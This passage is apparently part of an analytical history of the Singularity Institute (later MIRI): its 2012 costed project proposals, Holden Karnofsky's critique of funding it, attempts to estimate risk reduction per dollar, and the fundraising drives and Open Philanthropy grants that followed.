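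Berg's story supports the advice to work through sympathetic researchers, since a fellow scientist persuaded him. The study was meant to find out what makes scientists act on their concerns, but it couldn't show this because it describes people who acted without comparing them with colleagues who had the same information and continued their work. Sotala left readers to judge which of the scientists' approaches had worked.

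Berg's campaign led to a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where about 140 experts drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA. MIRI later examined the case. Its *New report* (2015) summarizes a 67-page investigation by Katja Grace, which concluded that the dangers behind the conference "turned out to be effectively nonexistent." Experts disagreed about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. Still, the conference seems to have improved laboratory safety and may have helped scientists avoid regulation. It is an awkward precedent for AI risk because the scientists were worried about experiments they were about to do, while SI was worried about machines that might be decades away.

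### Strategic research

Muehlhauser's example of useful strategic research was a study of nuclear reactor safety led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT. In 1975 Rasmussen's team worked out how equipment failures and operator mistakes could combine to cause an accident, and estimated the odds. The team found that small leaks and human error had received too little attention relative to the sudden break of a large pipe. Four years later, a stuck valve and confused operators caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

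The example makes strategic research on AI look easier than it is. Rasmussen's team could inspect working reactors and look up how often pumps and valves failed, but there was no AGI to inspect in 2012. Muehlhauser also conceded that the Future of Humanity Institute was better placed than SI to do this work, and he gave no cost estimates, so donors couldn't tell what SI would add or how much it would cost.

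Muehlhauser later reported in MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) that an in-depth analysis on the institute's blog took 10 to 60 hours of work, which would cost $250 to $1,500 at the $25 an hour he had used for the wiki. MIRI published nine such analyses in 2013, including Sotala's history of concerned scientists. It also published longer strategic papers, including Yudkowsky's on the economics of self-improving AI and one it had commissioned from Grace on how fast algorithms improve.

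Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much this way. He thought it might take "10 PhD theses worth of work" to get a 2:1 update about an important strategic question, such as when AGI would arrive. A 2:1 update comes from evidence that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. It would move someone who thought the claim 50% likely to 67%.

He decided that MIRI should stop taking on large strategic projects and instead explain what it already knew and describe open questions for others to study. Interviews with experts also seemed a better use of time, since each took only a few hours of staff work, and MIRI had done 16 in the second half of 2013. Muehlhauser's concession about Oxford proved correct. MIRI's staff had spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which was published in 2014 and became the best-known work of strategic research on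 AI risk.

### A Friendly AI team

The last proposal, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, described SI's most ambitious plan, to host the people who would build a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser wasn't sure that SI should ever have such a team. But he argued that preparing for one would help anyway, because SI would become a better organization and would gather talented people who cared about AI risk and would be useful whatever SI decided to do with them.

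Much of the organizational work was mundane, such as hiring a bookkeeper, improving the website and preparing slides for major donors. It would be harder to find what Muehlhauser called "superhero mathematicians," who had to be as good at mathematics as medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and also altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing AI risk. He thought that the number of such people on Earth "may be very close to 0." SI would therefore have to create them by finding people with enough mathematical ability, teaching them about rationality and AI risk, and giving the most committed ones a three-month trial. He wrote that these plans would cost money but did not give an amount.

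Many readers asked why SI was so fond of the Olympiad. Muehlhauser replied that he meant a level of ability, which people could show in other ways, and asked whether anyone knew of better predictors. One reader suggested past research, but few students have done any. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2018) later gave SI some support. It found that Olympiad gold medalists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as people with PhDs from the ten best American programs. This is strong evidence of the medalists' mathematical ability, but not of the other qualities on Muehlhauser's list.

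A more serious problem was who would check the team's ideas. SI seemed to want one philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, and several mathematicians. If nobody else on the team was good at philosophy, a reader asked, "how will the others catch his mistakes?" The reader thought SI shouldn't build the team at all unless it could recruit a second philosophical thinker, because a small group working in secret on a problem that might decide humanity's future needs at least two people who can tell when the foundations are wrong.

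The team could also undermine SI's other work. AGI researchers would find it easier to dismiss warnings from a competitor, and donors might be put off by a secret project. One reader imagined SI telling a potential donor that it had decided to train high schoolers because it couldn't find any researchers it could trust. Muehlhauser argued that preparing for a team would help in any case, but announcing the plan could do this damage even if the team never formed.

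SI began acting on the proposal within months. In November 2012 it held a one-week workshop for four researchers, which went well enough that in early 2013 the institute made Friendly AI research its main focus. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 35 researchers attended its five workshops that year. MIRI did create at least one of the people it was looking for. Nate Soares, who was among those 35, had quickly improved his mathematics by studying textbooks from MIRI's recommended list, and he later ran the institute.

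One of the main problems at the workshops concerned an AI that is trying to build a better version of itself and acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. Before switching on its successor, it must be confident that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The AI therefore can't fully approve a successor that reasons the way it does, even though it relies on the same reasoning for its own actions.

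Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI produced about as much public research on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all its previous years combined. At the end of the year, Yudkowsky was still its only full-time researcher. Four people ran operations, and MIRI expected to hire two workshop participants. Almost all the participants were under 30. Muehlhauser now wanted more experienced ones, who would know the related literature and how to write for journals, which supported some readers' earlier objection to recruiting only the young.

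He had also become less strict about requiring a commitment to reducing AI risk. Many of the problems could be presented as ordinary mathematics or computer science, so people who didn't care about the risk could work on them. But those who did care had made the most progress, because others tended to drift toward interesting questions that were no use to SI.

The team meant to build a Friendly AI never formed. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the largely private research program it had started in 2017 had mostly failed. By then its leaders had little hope of solving the problem in time. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research and began arguing for an international agreement to stop anyone from building superhuman AI.

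## The series as a case for donating: Karnofsky's critique, the missing benefit side and the money that followed

GiveWell's readers had repeatedly asked it to evaluate SI. Karnofsky answered them in May 2012 with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique he posted on LessWrong instead of GiveWell's blog. Muehlhauser read a draft and accepted much of it before it was posted. He said Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or mistaken in ways that SI had never clearly explained.

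### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if SI built an extremely powerful AI with a goal it believed to be Friendly, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the reasoning. He cited Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where researchers often prove a scheme secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure." Cryptographers have had decades to learn from such mistakes, while SI would be relying on an untested theory the first time it switched the AI on.

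He also thought SI had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool." A tool works out the best action and leaves the user to decide whether to take it, as Google Maps does with routes, whereas an "agent" carries out the action itself. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected AGI could too. People could then use a tool AGI to work out how to make an agent safe, and would have little need for theories that SI had developed without one.

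Karnofsky doubted that anyone would ever use SI's theory, even if it was sound. He thought specialized AI might transform the world long before AGI arrived, and he compared some of SI's work to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use." He concluded that SI would most likely not affect the risk of extinction, and that if it did, it would increase the risk.

His complaints about the organization were easier to check. SI had few impressive endorsements and had not set goals that outsiders could measure it against. Its staff seemed to think they were unusually rational but had achieved little to show it, and they spent most of their time on work other than AI theory. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from SI, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky liked what he had seen of Muehlhauser and Helm, but they were too new for him to judge.

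Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a donation. Karnofsky called this a form of "Pascal's mugging," after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises something so enormous that you feel obliged to hand over your wallet, however unlikely the story. He had explained in 2010, in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit*, that he didn't object to small probabilities in themselves, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had confidence in the numbers. But he wouldn't pay just because he couldn't think of a probability low enough for a story with no serious evidence behind it.

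Nick Beckstead, who would later investigate MIRI for Open Philanthropy, replied in the same thread that you can be sure a probability is above some threshold without knowing the probability itself. He thought a lifetime of effective donations could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by one in a billion, but admitted he couldn't show this.

Karnofsky advised donors who cared about extinction to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that pays out to charities later, on the donor's recommendation. He thought withholding money from SI would serve SI's own mission better than donating, partly because it would give SI a reason to improve.

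### Which objections a price list could answer

In January 2012, Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that SI now implied it could use more money but had shown no interest in spelling out how. The series explained how SI could use it. It also let donors check SI's progress, since anyone could see after two years whether SI had produced a wiki.

The price list did less to answer Karnofsky's complaint about how SI spent its time, because most of the proposals were for explaining, recruiting and persuading. Muehlhauser defended this focus on 10 July in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He argued that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of suitable mathematicians. SI had neither, so it had concentrated on building a movement that could provide both.

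Muehlhauser responded to the arguments about AI by saying that a tool could also cause havoc, so people building one would need the same experts SI wanted to recruit. He added that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might build an agent. The series could not settle any of this. If Karnofsky was right that a Friendly AI team would make extinction more likely, donors should not fund one, however little it cost.

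One reader told Muehlhauser that a claim to be exceptionally good at turning money into risk reduction was extraordinary and needed extraordinary evidence. In the same discussion, Muehlhauser described the series as a list of things that SI was already doing, or could do almost immediately with enough money. The list is useful, but it isn't evidence that any of the projects would work.

Karnofsky similarly said in his response that Muehlhauser had argued for how good it would be to deal with AI risk, "not how likely a donor is to be able to help do so." He also thought that the broader SI made its mission, the more impressive it had to be, because donors would have fewer specific results to judge it by. Wei Dai asked what an organization that met this standard would look like, and how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if SI's donors moved their money into funds. I think this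 was the best question anyone put to Karnofsky, because waiting only helps if there is eventually something better to fund.

The theft led to Muehlhauser's most direct offer to let donors pay for something specific, an audit. A reader said that a friend studying accounting would never donate to an organization without audited books. Muehlhauser replied that SI was hiring a bookkeeper but needed money for an audit, and he promised to honor any donation earmarked for one.

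### How much risk a dollar removes

The series let donors compare the price of a $462,000 wiki with that of a $20,000 paper, but it gave no estimate of how much either would reduce AI risk.

A LessWrong member tried to supply one in *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, written after an evening of brainstorming at a rationality camp. The model assumes that one researcher, chosen at random, will have the insight that makes AGI possible, and that humanity survives only if that researcher takes safety seriously. Good papers in the right journals would persuade some researchers who don't yet do so. The reduction in risk per dollar is then

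A × R / (100 × C)

where A is the probability that someone creates an AGI, R is the fraction of researchers whom 100 good papers would persuade, and C is the cost of one paper. The post sets A at 10%, R at 30% and C at $100,000, roughly the cost of employing a graduate student for a year. A hundred papers would therefore cost $10 million and reduce the risk by 3 percentage points, or 3 in a billion per dollar. With 7 billion people alive, that is about 21 expected lives saved per dollar. The post gives "a little over two," which is too low by a factor of ten.

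The writer found even the lower figure suspiciously good, but couldn't think of anything that would make it a thousand times too high. Yudkowsky objected that a researcher who worries about safety still doesn't know how to build a safe AI. At best, he said, you might persuade that researcher to quit, and then the next one would destroy the world instead. Another commenter said that careless teams would probably work faster, so the winner would not be random. These are objections to the model's structure, so better estimates of A, R and C would not resolve them.

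AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016) instead uses the cost of dealing with asteroids and climate change as a rough guide to the cost of reducing other extinction risks. Finding and deflecting asteroids might cost $250 million a year, but asteroids are so unlikely to kill everyone that a 0.01% reduction in the probability of extinction would cost $58.1 billion a year at the same rate. The cheapest option was geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, at $1.1 billion a year or more, and the most expensive was cutting carbon emissions, at up to $3.5 trillion.

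Neither SI nor AI Impacts applied these figures to the wiki. At $1.1 billion a year from 2015 to 2100, a 0.01% reduction costs about $95 billion. To be as cost-effective, the $462,000 wiki would have to reduce the probability of extinction by about 5 in 10 billion, half of what Beckstead thought a lifetime of donations could do. By the formula for safety papers, the same $462,000 would reduce the risk by about 0.14 percentage points, nearly three million times as much.

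The two estimates are so far apart that they give a donor almost no help. AI Impacts warned that its figures were very approximate. Its climate figures start from a guess that climate change has a 0.01% chance of causing something close to extinction, and most of the money would go toward preventing lesser harms. They are also for solving the whole problem, and the first dollars spent on a neglected problem may do much more good than the last. But nobody knew whether SI's work would reduce the risk at all, and an estimate of this kind can't set a minimum on the good done by work that might be useless or harmful.

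Muehlhauser therefore had good reason to stick to prices. A figure for risk reduction would have been mostly guesswork, while readers could check the hours and dollars, and they found mistakes in them. Donors could combine the prices with their own views about how much a wiki or a summer program would help.

How much SI could usefully spend was also uncertain. SI's recent history gave some support to the reader who doubted that its management could handle more than about twice its budget. Yudkowsky had written in a comment on Karnofsky's critique that recent improvements in how SI was run could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that many of them had cost very little and came straight out of a *For Dummies* book on running nonprofits. If so, SI had earlier lacked good management more than money.

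### The fundraising drives of 2012

SI began a matching drive in July, offering to double donations up to a total of $150,000. The appeal, MIRI (2012), referred readers to the series for details of what SI might do with more money. Donors could earmark gifts for CFAR, but not for any of the nine proposals.

The drive had raised $70,000 by 20 July, according to *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012). Donors gave the remaining $80,000 in the next nine days, and the match brought the total to $300,000. SI reached its goal despite Karnofsky's critique, though nobody can say how much SI would have raised without the critique.

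MIRI's August newsletter featured Robin Powell, who had given $200 a month since 2004 and was SI's eighth-largest publicly listed donor, with a total of just over $20,000. Powell had spent hundreds of hours researching similar groups and thought SI was the only one working on the right problem, Friendly AI. He didn't mention any particular project. One donor is weak evidence, but Muehlhauser seems to have worried that supporters gave mainly because they liked SI, and that detailed explanations would just give them more to disagree with.

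In December SI offered to match another $115,000. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) lists the series among the year's accomplishments and mentions further projects that SI was still assessing for "likely cost and strategic impact," the second of which the series had left out. The drive was due to end on 5 January but ran until 20 January, when it reached its goal and brought in $230,000, according to MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013). Eleven people had put up the matching money for the two drives, which made up half of the $530,000 total. SI did not attribute any of the money raised to the series.

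### Larger donors

MIRI's income grew slowly at first. *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (Soares, 2015) reported that the drive brought in $631,957 from 263 donors, the most MIRI had ever raised in one drive. Its income for the whole year was $1.6 million, about the same as in 2012.

According to MIRI (2016), the $500,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2016 was MIRI's largest grant at the time. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but its advisers were unimpressed by most of the research they reviewed. They compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also thought the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

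Open Philanthropy gave the smaller sum partly because its own assessment of the research might be wrong, given how few people were qualified to judge it. It also credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right goals long before most people paid attention to it, and with helping to start CFAR and SPARC. SPARC was one of the projects in the series, so at least one of the nine proposals produced something a major funder later counted in MIRI's favor.

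By then, Karnofsky had become more concerned about AI risk and more hopeful about work that lacks quick feedback, as he described in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He had once thought the distinction between tools and agents might explain why AI experts weren't worried. He changed his view after getting to know AI researchers and seeing how people responded to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, among other things.

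A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. An outstanding machine learning researcher had given a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction," a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical of the research overall, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable." This resembles the argument from small chances that Karnofsky had rejected in 2012, except that an expert's opinion now supported it. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records another $2,652,500 over two years. The three grants total about $6.9 million, almost fifteen times the cost of the wiki.

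Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says he gets much of the credit for making the institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors. He joined GiveWell as a research analyst and later became a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, working on AI governance and policy. He was not one of the three people whose judgments Open Philanthropy reported when it explained the 2016 grant.

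Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and Longterm Wiki lists 2,625 of its grants, many of them for causes other than AI. Smaller projects still ask for money much as Muehlhauser did. SPARC's 2026 appeal gave the camp's running cost and number of students, which works out to $3,300 to $5,000 a student, and left donors to judge how much good the camp would do.
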